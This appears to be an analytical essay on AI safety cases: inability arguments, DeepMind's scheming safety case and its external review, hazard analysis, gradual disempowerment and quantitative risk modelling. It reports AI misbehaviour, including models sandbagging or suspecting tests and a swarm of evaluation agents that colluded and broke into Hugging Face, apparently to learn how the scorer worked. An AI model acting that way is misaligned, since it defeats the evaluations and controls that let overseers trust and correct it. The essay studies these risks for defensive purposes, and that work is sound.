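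How thoroughly evaluators must draw out a system's abilities depends on the threat. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators need only do this better than attackers. Evaluators can gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training, or by training the model further on the dangerous task. They would lose most of this advantage if someone stole the model or the developer published it. For a system that acts against its developers' wishes, evaluators would have to find the true limit of its abilities, because the system might use abilities that no tester managed to draw out.

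Barnett and Thiergart conclude that current testing methods cannot establish upper bounds on what a system can do. That is right if an upper bound means proof, but it gives too little weight to the evidence from skilled people trying seriously for months to elicit a capability and failing. They also suggest that later systems may rely less on scaffolding, which should make jumps like the one from 5% to 100% rarer.

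Deliberate underperformance is a growing concern, however. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of it. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported that its new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company said this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model that suspects a test does not necessarily underperform, but its low score is weaker evidence of inability. Training the model on examples of success may reveal hidden abilities, though only for tasks where people can supply the examples.

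### One missing ability may be enough

An inability argument does not need a full harm model if every pathway to harm goes through the same bottleneck. Suppose nobody can rob a bank without opening its vault. If an AI system cannot help anyone open the vault, it does not matter how good it is at disarming alarms or fooling guards, or what the robbers would do with the money. The tester does not have to work out which combinations of skills are dangerous, since every dangerous combination includes opening the vault.

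Separate pathways can have separate bottlenecks. The two routes in the earlier robbery example shared no skill, but failing at social engineering and at either lockpicking or planning would still be enough to rule out both routes.

This is the best defence of safety cases written without a harm model, and it has a simple mathematical form. Let *b* be the chance that anyone completes the bottleneck step, and *u* the chance of a catastrophe by a route that avoids it. Then

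P(catastrophe) ≤ *b* + *u*.

The bound holds however little the developer knows about the rest of the chain. Better tests can reduce the uncertainty about *b*, but they don't affect *u*. If the developer shows that *b* is 1 in 10,000, but *u* might be as high as 1 in 100, the total could be slightly more than 1 in 100. To show that *u* is small, the developer has to know that no other route exists, which is the question of completeness.

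How certain a bottleneck is depends on its source. Physics guarantees that every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, however clever the plan. But because this bottleneck is a material, the safety argument rests on who controls uranium and plutonium, not on what an AI system can do. Bottlenecks that depend on skill are less certain, because people can often substitute one skill for another.

Google DeepMind published a safety case of this kind in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming system could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. By this argument, a system that lacks either cannot cause such harm by scheming, and DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked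 both.

A team of six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) dispute that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. They give two examples of great damage from a single change that passed through ordinary controls:

- In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
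- In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

The Knight Capital loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the minimum for severe harm. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike cases were also both accidents, and a saboteur who wanted to act repeatedly might well need more stealth. But the CrowdStrike case shows that one bad change made from a privileged position can do severe damage, and an AI system that writes code could be in such a position. DeepMind supported its claim that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm with only a short paragraph of analogy.

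The reviewers found the evidence that the abilities were missing only slightly more convincing. They considered it moderate support for the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but weak support for the claim that it would lack the abilities in use. They also pointed out that developers are trying to build some of these abilities, because a product that understands its situation is more useful. This kind of bottleneck may therefore last only until the next model.

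Requiring two abilities also gives less protection than it seems to. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on DeepMind's case and notes that the claims about both abilities rest on the same testing method. A model that recognises tests could therefore distort both sets of results. The paper relies mainly on control measures and other safeguards, and finds a strong case for dropping the inability branch.

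An attacker may get around even a real bottleneck by hiring an expert, buying a tool, or using a second AI system for the step that the first one fails. The system may also find a route that people have never used because it requires more patience or calculation than they can manage. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that autonomous systems might cause harm in "inhuman ways" that do not require competence at the proxy tasks.

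### Starting from the damage

Companies gave little explanation of how they had chosen most of their thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, tried to supply some reasoning in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). A tripwire capability is one dangerous enough to warrant such a threshold. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

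He proposed five criteria for a good tripwire:

- A plausible threat model connects the ability to a risk for society.
- Reducing the risk may require difficult safeguards that take time to prepare.
- Without those safeguards, the potential damage is very high.
- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a test.
- The ability might emerge relatively soon.

His criterion for potential damage was a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. This estimate takes defences into account, so AI that is good at fraud might not qualify, because banks would respond to the first losses before the total became catastrophic.

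Six candidates seemed to meet the criteria:

| Area | Candidate tripwire: AI that can... |
|---|---|
| Known weapons | advise a non-expert well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon |
| Advanced weapons | raise moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts |
| Persuasion | greatly increase the number of people whose views or actions a campaign can change per dollar |
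| Cyber operations | bring a moderately resourced state up to the technical level of the top intelligence services |
| Software flaws | greatly speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new flaws |
| AI research | do the work of a top company's research teams at similar cost, or greatly speed up AI progress |

The damage estimates are uneven. For biological weapons, Karnofsky points to the trillions of dollars that COVID-19 cost. For software flaws, he cites the 2017 NotPetya attack, which caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. He considers the two cyber tripwires less well supported than some of the others, and he gives no damage figure for persuasion. He and his collaborators made rough estimates for each threat, but he acknowledges that none of the threat modelling had yet led to an in-depth public report.

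Karnofsky therefore starts from the harm but says little about how an ability would lead to it. His criteria can identify abilities worth testing for, but they cannot show that a system without those abilities is safe. He did not mean the list to be exhaustive.

Karnofsky's idea of a limit eval is more directly useful to an inability argument. A limit eval is the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice, such as having an AI system guide amateurs through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Evaluators can then design cheaper tests of the abilities that passing the limit eval requires. If a system fails one of these, that is evidence that it would also fail the limit eval. But if a system passes the limit eval, evaluators have no practical way to show that it lacks the dangerous ability, and he thinks that developers should then act as if the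 system may have it.

### What the evaluation reports leave out

Critics of the evaluation reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published in 2025 said the companies listed scores without explaining why the scores implied safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on several biology tests, but the company did not explain why it thought the model lacked dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind did make a bottleneck claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro, saying that the model did not consistently get users through the key stages of making a weapon. But it gave detailed results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

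Anthropic's 2026 reports answer part of this criticism. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument about misaligned AI as numbered claims, so readers can now see which one to dispute. The claims include "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and "Threat modeling is sufficient". The report also lists ways the argument might fail, for instance if relevant abilities change suddenly as models grow. It devotes about two pages to the claim about threat modelling and nine to the one about covert capabilities.

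The reasoning about weapons has also become more specific. Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while CB-2 concerns novel weapons. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report released with the model, Anthropic wrote that the limiting factor for novel weapons is rare expert talent, which the model could not functionally replace. This is a bottleneck argument, and it means the tests should check whether a model can replace that talent.

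It is still unclear what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. For Mythos 5.2, the company had teams of experts use the model on two harmless projects, one about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage project, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. But no submission has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

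Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed CB-2, but he asks what score would have shown that it had. He also doubts that this method will detect a crossing in advance, because each model improves modestly on the last and one will eventually overcome the remaining weaknesses. The low feasibility scores are good evidence that the model cannot replace an expert's judgement over 16 hours, but weaker evidence about its value to a state programme that has years to work and its own scientists to discard the bad ideas.

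Tests with expert participants are slow to repeat for every model. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, pointed out how much the decision depended on these tests. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was an RNA sequence design task from May 2026.

### Which inability claims remain

By November 2026, developers had given up some of their inability claims and were hedging others:

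| Ability | Developer's position |
|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic treats its strongest models as having it |
| Replacing the rare experts needed for novel weapons | Anthropic says its models lack it, with some uncertainty |
| Automating AI research | Anthropic says its models remain below its threshold, which critics dispute |
| Critical cyber capability, the top level in OpenAI's safety framework | OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra has it |

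Anthropic's claim about novel weapons has weakened over the year. In June, Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The definition of the threshold also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of company documents, the earlier wording described help to moderately resourced teams backed by experts, while the new wording requires a model that can functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic describes this as a clarification, but if the record is accurate, a model could greatly help a skilled team and remain below the new threshold.

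A shortage of expertise is also least of an obstacle for a skilled team. In September, CBS News reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. If such users already have the rare expertise, the model's inability to replace it is little reassurance.

For less powerful models, Anthropic argues by comparison. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the threshold for automating AI research because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This is reasonable and takes little work, but it makes the safety case for several models depend on a single judgement about the strongest one. Judgements of that kind are disputed for later models. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, and Mowshowitz objects that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company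 by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, though Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in ability.

OpenAI moved away from arguing inability in cybersecurity over about seven months. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" cyber capability as a precaution, without claiming to have proved it. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level, as *Path to Astra* explains. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the full capability.

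Anthropic takes a similar approach with its newest models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) the company explains that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow it to offer Fable to everyone. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. In these areas, the safety case for general release now depends on whether the safeguards will keep people from using the model's dangerous capabilities, rather than on the model lacking them.

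## Whether every route to harm has been listed

A safeguard, like an AI's lack of some ability, only protects against routes to harm that somebody has thought of. A list of routes to harm is complete if it includes every route that would change the decision to deploy if people knew about it. It does not have to include every conceivable accident.

A safety case does not account for harm from pathways missing from its list. Suppose a developer lists 20 pathways and shows that each has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of leading to a catastrophe. Together they contribute at most 1 in 5,000 per year. If there is also a 1% chance that the developer has overlooked a pathway with a 5% chance per year of leading to a catastrophe, that adds 1 in 2,000 per year, more than all the listed pathways together. The omission also affects the rest of the safety work, because evaluators write tests for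 the listed pathways, engineers build safeguards against them, and monitoring staff watch for signs of them.

The people who assess a safety case may not notice what it leaves out. For example, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer who wants an argument of manageable size may define the setting more narrowly than the one in which people will use the system. The safety case then omits harms outside that setting, even though no one has argued that they are unlikely.

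### Why a reactor is easier

A nuclear reactor has one purpose and stays in one place. Radioactive material generally has to escape from the fuel, the reactor vessel and the containment building before radiation can harm the public, so engineers can list what could breach each barrier. These lists have still had gaps. In 2011 a tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi at once, although the plant had several in case one failed.

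Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical methods assume engineers can broadly identify and specify failures in advance. For an electricity grid, engineers can draw the generators, lines and breakers, and combine their failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that a modern AI model has no such parts, and that its developers keep changing it through further training and new releases. They compare modelling it to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

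The range of settings in which a model is used is also open-ended. The same model may write software for a hospital, a bank and an army, each of which connects it to different tools and can suffer different harms. No single barrier, like a reactor's containment building, stands between the model and all of them. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that it is "impossible to enumerate all the ways AI could cause harm", and aim for a systematic search that covers a wide range of hazards in less detail.

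### Methods for building the list

A hypothetical company supplies patient-records software to 200 hospitals and uses an AI coding agent to write updates. An engineer reviews each update, and a safety team can stop the agent.

The method of Wisakanto and colleagues begins with four aspects of the system: what it can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and the parts of society it might affect. The assessor traces pathways forward from the first three. The agent can write code, knows the records software and can submit updates, so it might introduce a fault that makes records unreadable in all 200 hospitals. It might also succeed at a harmful task, such as creating a hidden way into the hospitals' networks for an employee who wants one. Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to look for harms from success, harms from failure, and combinations of the two. For example, an agent could be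 excellent at speeding up the software but fail to recognise that the process it removed was a safety check.

The assessor also traces pathways backwards from the harm. Patients suffer if doctors don't have the right information about their allergies or medication, which might happen because the records are unavailable, wrong or attached to the wrong person. The assessor then asks how the agent could contribute to each of these failures. The assessor may also find that nurses no longer know how to run a ward on paper, which makes even a short outage dangerous. An assessor who started from the agent's abilities could easily miss this, because it concerns the hospitals, not the agent.

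Another exercise is to raise one aspect to the highest level plausible for the system while holding the others fixed. For example, if the agent could release updates without review, a single fault could reach every hospital within minutes. This can reveal a pathway to harm that would open after a small change in how the company uses the agent.

Flowcharts are simpler, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* has one for each of six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and conflict between states. Each goes from a hazard to an event and then to a consequence. For the records company, the hazard is an agent that can change hospital software, the event is the release of a bad update, and the consequence is harm to patients. The flowchart shows where a safeguard could interrupt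 the sequence, for instance by sending each update to one hospital first.

Each flowchart covers only one scenario, as the paper acknowledges, and some are much less specific than others. The one for sudden loss of control follows a work of fiction, and the conflict that begins with a destabilised world "could be triggered by any event". When a link in a chart is that vague, a safety case has very little to rule out.

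In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst names the losses to prevent, the hazardous states that could lead to them, and the people and machines that are supposed to keep the system out of those states. These controllers can act unsafely by failing to take a control action, taking it when they should not, taking it at the wrong time, or applying it for too long or not long enough. The analyst then looks for reasons each of these might happen.

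At the records company, the safety team's order to stop the agent might come after the update has gone out, perhaps because the warning sat in a queue or the order needed approval from a manager who was asleep. This can happen without anyone making a mistake or any part breaking. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems in general, that a loss can occur even when every component in the control loop works properly. A conventional fault tree looks for failed components, so it could miss such a loss.

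*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied STPA to a scenario from an existing safety case sketch and found that it could identify causes a less structured analysis may miss. At the time, AI companies did not describe in detail any structured method for finding and analysing hazards.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA and two related methods to study a coding agent inside a generic AI company that they reconstructed from public documents. They assumed the company already had logging, automated monitoring, human code review and restrictions on what the agent could do, and asked what could still go wrong.

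One method looks for gaps in a plan for controlling a system. Applying it to AI companies' published frameworks revealed four important duties with no named owner, including the power to pause or restrict a system. The frameworks named someone who could temporarily widen a deployment but nobody who could narrow it. The companies may well have assigned these duties internally, but an outside reviewer cannot tell.

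STPA itself produced scenarios like the late stop order. The third method asks how controls that work as designed can weaken through ordinary use, and it suggested four ways:

- Under pressure to get work done, staff grant more and more exceptions to permissions and drop monitoring rules that have caught nothing real, while review requirements stay the same as the volume of code grows. Several safeguards then weaken together.
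- A new model arrives while the monitoring is still adjusted to the old one.
- The agent's code and tests accumulate until they become the standard by which people judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation of a change alongside the code and end up checking whether the code fits the explanation.

All four could happen at the records company, and testing the agent alone would reveal none of them. But Carlucci and colleagues had no data from inside a company showing that any of this happens in practice. The third method also assumes that people and machines are doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

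They also acknowledge that other analysts could start from the same documents and find different hazards. They used language models to generate some of the scenarios, and they regard the results as candidates for a company to check. A structured method makes the choices behind a list of hazards easier to inspect, but the analyst still decides where the system ends and which losses count.

### Google DeepMind's list and the reviewers' list

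Six outside reviewers from a governance taskforce, a university and the risk-management organisation SaferAI made their own list of routes to harm when they reviewed DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its top claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end.

DeepMind argued that the model lacked the stealth and awareness to cause severe harm by scheming. The argument drew on three threat models: sabotage of code, research and decisions. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, these were a useful start, but DeepMind provided no structured record of causes and severity, no sign of a recognised hazard analysis, and no argument that the list was complete.

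The reviewers first had to work out what system they were reviewing. The safety case covered "internal deployment", but they could not tell whether this meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They drew their own model of the system with 11 components, including the language model, the tools, the memory, the monitors and the people who can intervene. DeepMind's evaluations tested only the language model.

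They then brainstormed pathways and found two families, each of which can begin with or without a model that works against its developers:

| | A misaligned model acts deliberately | People create the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening the safety infrastructure | The model leaves gaps in the defences that a later model exploits | Staff rely on the model until they no longer understand the system well enough to control it |
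| Direct harm | The model acts on its own to cause severe damage | Human error leaves the model operating in unsafe conditions, and harm follows |

A pathway from the first row can make one from the second more likely and more severe, because it weakens defences against direct harm. This is a problem for a safety case about a single model, because the model that weakens defences may never cause severe harm itself. DeepMind limited its claim to the model and its immediate successors over about four months, but the reviewers thought that harm by this route might take months or years.

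For the over-reliance pathway, the model needs only the ability to act autonomously, which developers are trying to build. It does not need stealth, situational awareness or bad intent. The reviewers considered this pathway highly plausible without strong oversight, and rated the plausibility of deliberate weakening as low to moderate but rising. These ratings came from a group discussion and were not based on data.

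DeepMind could fairly reply that over-reliance on a well-behaved model is not scheming and belongs in another safety case. But if each safety case covers one category of risk, somebody still has to check that the categories together cover every route to harm. DeepMind's framework tested for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment, and the reviewers noticed that some harms fit none of these neatly, such as mistakes, a person misusing a model that is also scheming, or several systems interacting.

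The reviewers concluded that the safety case had important gaps for a decision with such high stakes. They were unsure whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They also praised the company for setting out its argument more explicitly than most, and thought the shortcomings reflected the state of the field.

One recommendation is that reviewers always draw up their own list of pathways to harm and compare it with the developer's. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many pathways both have missed. Suppose one team lists 20 pathways and another lists 15, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all pathways, then its 15 are 60% of the total, which is 25. The two lists together contain 23 different pathways, so about two are missing from both.

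This estimate is probably too low, because teams that have read the same papers tend to think of the same pathways. Both teams will also miss pathways that are hard to imagine. To guard against this, the reviewers sensibly had members work alone before discussing their ideas.

### What safety engineers would change

Feakins and colleagues argue that the search for hazards should start before a developer builds the system and continue until the system is retired. For dangerous knowledge about weapons, this would mean asking what to leave out of the training data, then what later training can suppress, and then what safeguards the finished product needs. At each stage, the developer records which hazards remain and who has accepted the remaining risk. Without such a record, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision without scrutiny.

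Feakins and colleagues also question which hazards belong on the list. AI safety cases usually concern harm above a certain size, such as billions of dollars of damage. They ask whether a badly specified goal is a hazard only once it could do that much damage. If so, a developer may ignore a minor fault that would later become catastrophic. Keeping a log of all such hazards would help, but if it included every fault in a general-purpose system, the few that matter could be hard to find.

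Their own illustration shows how hard the problem is. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system will not lead to catastrophic impact, and it supports this by examining two hazardous events: help with weapons, and a system that only appears to share its developers' goals. They chose these as examples and do not argue that the two are enough to support the claim.

Researchers also disagree about who should look for the gaps. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, which a regulator would read alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the British Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. That history is a reason for caution, but it does not address the argument for giving someone an incentive to find missing pathways. The DeepMind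 review served much the same purpose with its three "counter-cases" against the safety argument.

### The Hugging Face incident as a check

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that a swarm of its agents had probably carried out the attack. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

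The incident, though not a catastrophe, is a useful check on earlier lists because the harm began in an evaluation, and most safety cases get their evidence from evaluations. DeepMind's three threat models did not include an attack launched from a test. But in April 2026, three months before the incident, the outside reviewers listed places from which a model could begin to do harm, including evaluation environments that were close to live systems and had overly broad permissions.

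That supports making a second list, although it was a single entry in an appendix about another company. The entry did not describe hundreds of agents working together, and it was so general that many different incidents would have matched it. DeepMind's categories could also have covered the event, since a break-in by agents under test could count as misalignment, but a category like misalignment does not prompt anyone to examine the test itself.

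In 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that testing a system in a less secure environment than before could count as internal deployment, which would need its own safety case. A developer could not base that safety case on the results of the test it was meant to permit, so the developer would have to rely on earlier tests in a more secure environment, or on an argument that the agents could not get out of the test environment.

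### Many systems at once

Clymer and colleagues divide everything a developer plans to deploy into subsystems, such as an agent together with the program that monitors it. The developer first argues that no subsystem is likely to cause a catastrophe by itself. The developer then identifies harmful strategies that are easier for a group of subsystems, estimates whether they could carry them out, and judges whether they would.

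A group of AI systems could cause harm in at least three ways. Many systems could misbehave at the same moment, before the developer has time to tighten its controls. Systems that run hospitals or power grids could threaten to stop working. Or a large group could pool its knowledge to do something that no member could do alone, which would undermine any argument that the systems are unable to cause harm if that argument is based on testing one copy.

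Measuring what a group of AI systems can do is difficult. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the same research task to 10, 100 and 1,000 systems to see how much the results improve, and estimating how many forbidden messages the systems could exchange undetected. In 2024 they thought it would be hard to train a thousand systems to seize control of a mock company as a test. The Hugging Face incident involved enough agents to suggest that groups of this size are no longer hypothetical, and it also suggests that agents' messages can provide evidence.

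Systems may also fail together without planning to. A jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its restrictions, can instruct the model to pass the same input on to others. Clymer and colleagues say a developer could argue that such a jailbreak will not spread far because the systems have different weaknesses, because their communication is restricted, or because the developer can quarantine the affected ones. The first argument is hard to maintain when the systems are millions of copies of the same model.

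The procedure covers only what one developer deploys. If one company's agents negotiate with another's, or if two hospital suppliers use different models that both depend on the same cloud service, neither company's safety case has to cover the combination. A regulator could require the companies to share the pathways to harm they have listed, but it would also need a model of how the deployments affect one another, which no single company can build from its own data.

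### Losing influence without an attack

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). On the decisive route, a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a very capable AI system, causes the catastrophe. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover until a further shock triggers a collapse. A safety case based on checking whether a system could cause a catastrophe may cover the decisive route, but the accumulative route may involve no such system.

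Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose their influence without any attack or shock. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. If AI can supply these instead, the institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Duvenaud, a co-author, told Filan in the interview about sabotage tests that people could be in a difficult position once AI matches human abilities, even if the systems do what people intend.

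*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* presents a version of this argument as a flowchart. In it, capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, they can no longer afford basic necessities, and they lose their autonomy. Developers can do little at the start of this pathway, because the hazard is a useful product that works. Governments would have to provide most possible safeguards, such as income support.

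The paper's historical parallel is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off US share values. The market had become dependent on fast trading algorithms over several years, but the crash took only minutes. It is good evidence that programs can interact in damaging ways that nobody intended, but much weaker evidence that humans could permanently lose influence, since prices recovered within the same half hour.

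A pathway this slow is difficult to test. A capability evaluation that finds nothing dangerous would not count against it, but some other observations would. If people keep finding well-paid work as AI spreads, the flowchart fails at the step where they lose their jobs. If jobs disappear but people receive enough income from taxes or ownership, it fails at the step where they lose necessities. Neither would fully answer Kulveit and colleagues, because people can be comfortable and still have no influence. Better evidence against their argument would be governments and companies continuing to restrict or remove AI systems when citizens object, even after coming to depend on those systems.

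Evidence of this kind could take decades to gather for a whole society, but much less time inside a company, because the over-reliance pathway in the DeepMind review is a small version of the same process. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking how much agent-written code each reviewer has to check, the quality of a sample of the reviews, the time between an alert and action on it, and the number of exceptions to the rules. If reviews stay thorough as the volume of code grows and exceptions do not accumulate, that is evidence against a gradual loss of control. Only the developers currently have these figures, and regulators do not generally require them to disclose any.

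## Risk models that put numbers on parts of the chain

After listing the routes to harm, someone still has to estimate how often each one would end in harm and how much damage it would do. Without those estimates, a developer cannot tell which routes matter most, or whether all of them together are rare enough to accept. Since 2025, a few research groups have tried to make such estimates for AI, mostly for cyberattacks, using methods that come largely from nuclear power.

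### The Reactor Safety Study

When work on the Reactor Safety Study began in the early 1970s, no large American reactor had ever melted down, so the study team, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, had no meltdowns to count. The team broke each possible accident into smaller events that did have a record, such as a pump failing to start, and calculated the accident's probability from the probabilities of those events.

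Fault trees supplied the chance of failure at each branch of an event tree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of emergency pumps fails if its motor breaks (4 times in 1,000), a valve sticks (3 in 1,000) or the power is off (3 in 1,000). The fault tree adds these chances because any one fault is enough, so the pumps fail about 1 time in 100. The event tree then multiplies the chances along each branch. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and each of two pump sets fails 1 time in 100, both fail and the core overheats once in 10 million years.

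The multiplication is valid only if the two sets fail independently. If a flood or a shared cable also disables both sets in 1 burst out of 1,000, the core overheats about once in 900,000 years, which is 11 times as often as the multiplication gives.

The study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the general method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The reviewers could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable.

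Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The study's ranking of dangers held up better than its estimate of the total risk, because it had identified small leaks and human error as larger sources of risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on.

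By 2011, commercial reactors around the world had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and five cores had melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, about seven times the rate the study estimated. The comparison is rough, because the study examined only American designs, and three of the five cores melted after the same tsunami.

Jackson and colleagues cite Rasmussen's study as an inspiration for modelling AI risk. Its history supports publishing imperfect numbers that others can correct. But Rasmussen's team had failure records for pumps and valves, and AI modellers have very little comparable data.

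### Six steps from a test score to a damage estimate

The most detailed attempt so far comes from SaferAI, the risk-management organisation that also took part in the review of DeepMind's safety case. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method in six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the risk.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
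3. Estimate these numbers for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how the baseline numbers would change if attackers had a system with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates, with their uncertainty, by Monte Carlo simulation.

In a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They started from combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, favoured those that had been common or where they expected AI to help, and dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking a power grid. The nine range from amateurs who alter the bank details on invoices to state intelligence services that steal secrets.

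One scenario concerns ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. The modellers assume ten gangs of about ten people, with each gang making 200 attempts a year. They take the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. For example, they give a gang that is inside a victim's network a 65% chance of spreading through it, and then an 80% chance of locking the files and disabling the backups. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds.

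A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and $165,000 in ransom. The ransom figure assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The baseline is therefore

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The modellers checked whether these numbers imply a believable criminal business. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransom, or $210,000 per member before costs. If everyone in the trade earned about as much, ransoms worldwide would total $600 million, compared with one published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This makes the baseline plausible, although the $600 million depends on the modellers' own guess that about 3,000 people work in the trade. Some of the inputs are also very uncertain. The estimates they consulted for the average ransom payment range from $106,000 to $3.9 million, partly because they cover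 different years and firms of different sizes.

### What the multiplication does

An invented example shows how sensitive such a model is. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt an attack twice a year. Each attack has five steps, each step succeeds half the time, and a successful attack costs the victim $10 million. The chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, so the 200 attempts lead to an average of 6.25 successes and $62.5 million of damage a year.

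If AI raises the chance of success at each step from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance of completing the attack rises to 0.078, which gives about 15.6 successes and $156 million in damage. Raising each step's chance by a fifth therefore multiplies the damage by about 2.5. An expert who overestimates every step's chance by a fifth would overestimate the damage by the same factor.

All this assumes that success at one step says nothing about success at the next. In practice some victims have hardly any defences and others have very good ones. In the extreme case, the five steps always succeed or fail together, and the chance of completing the attack is 0.5 instead of 0.031:

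| | Each step at 0.5 | Each step at 0.6 | Increase due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
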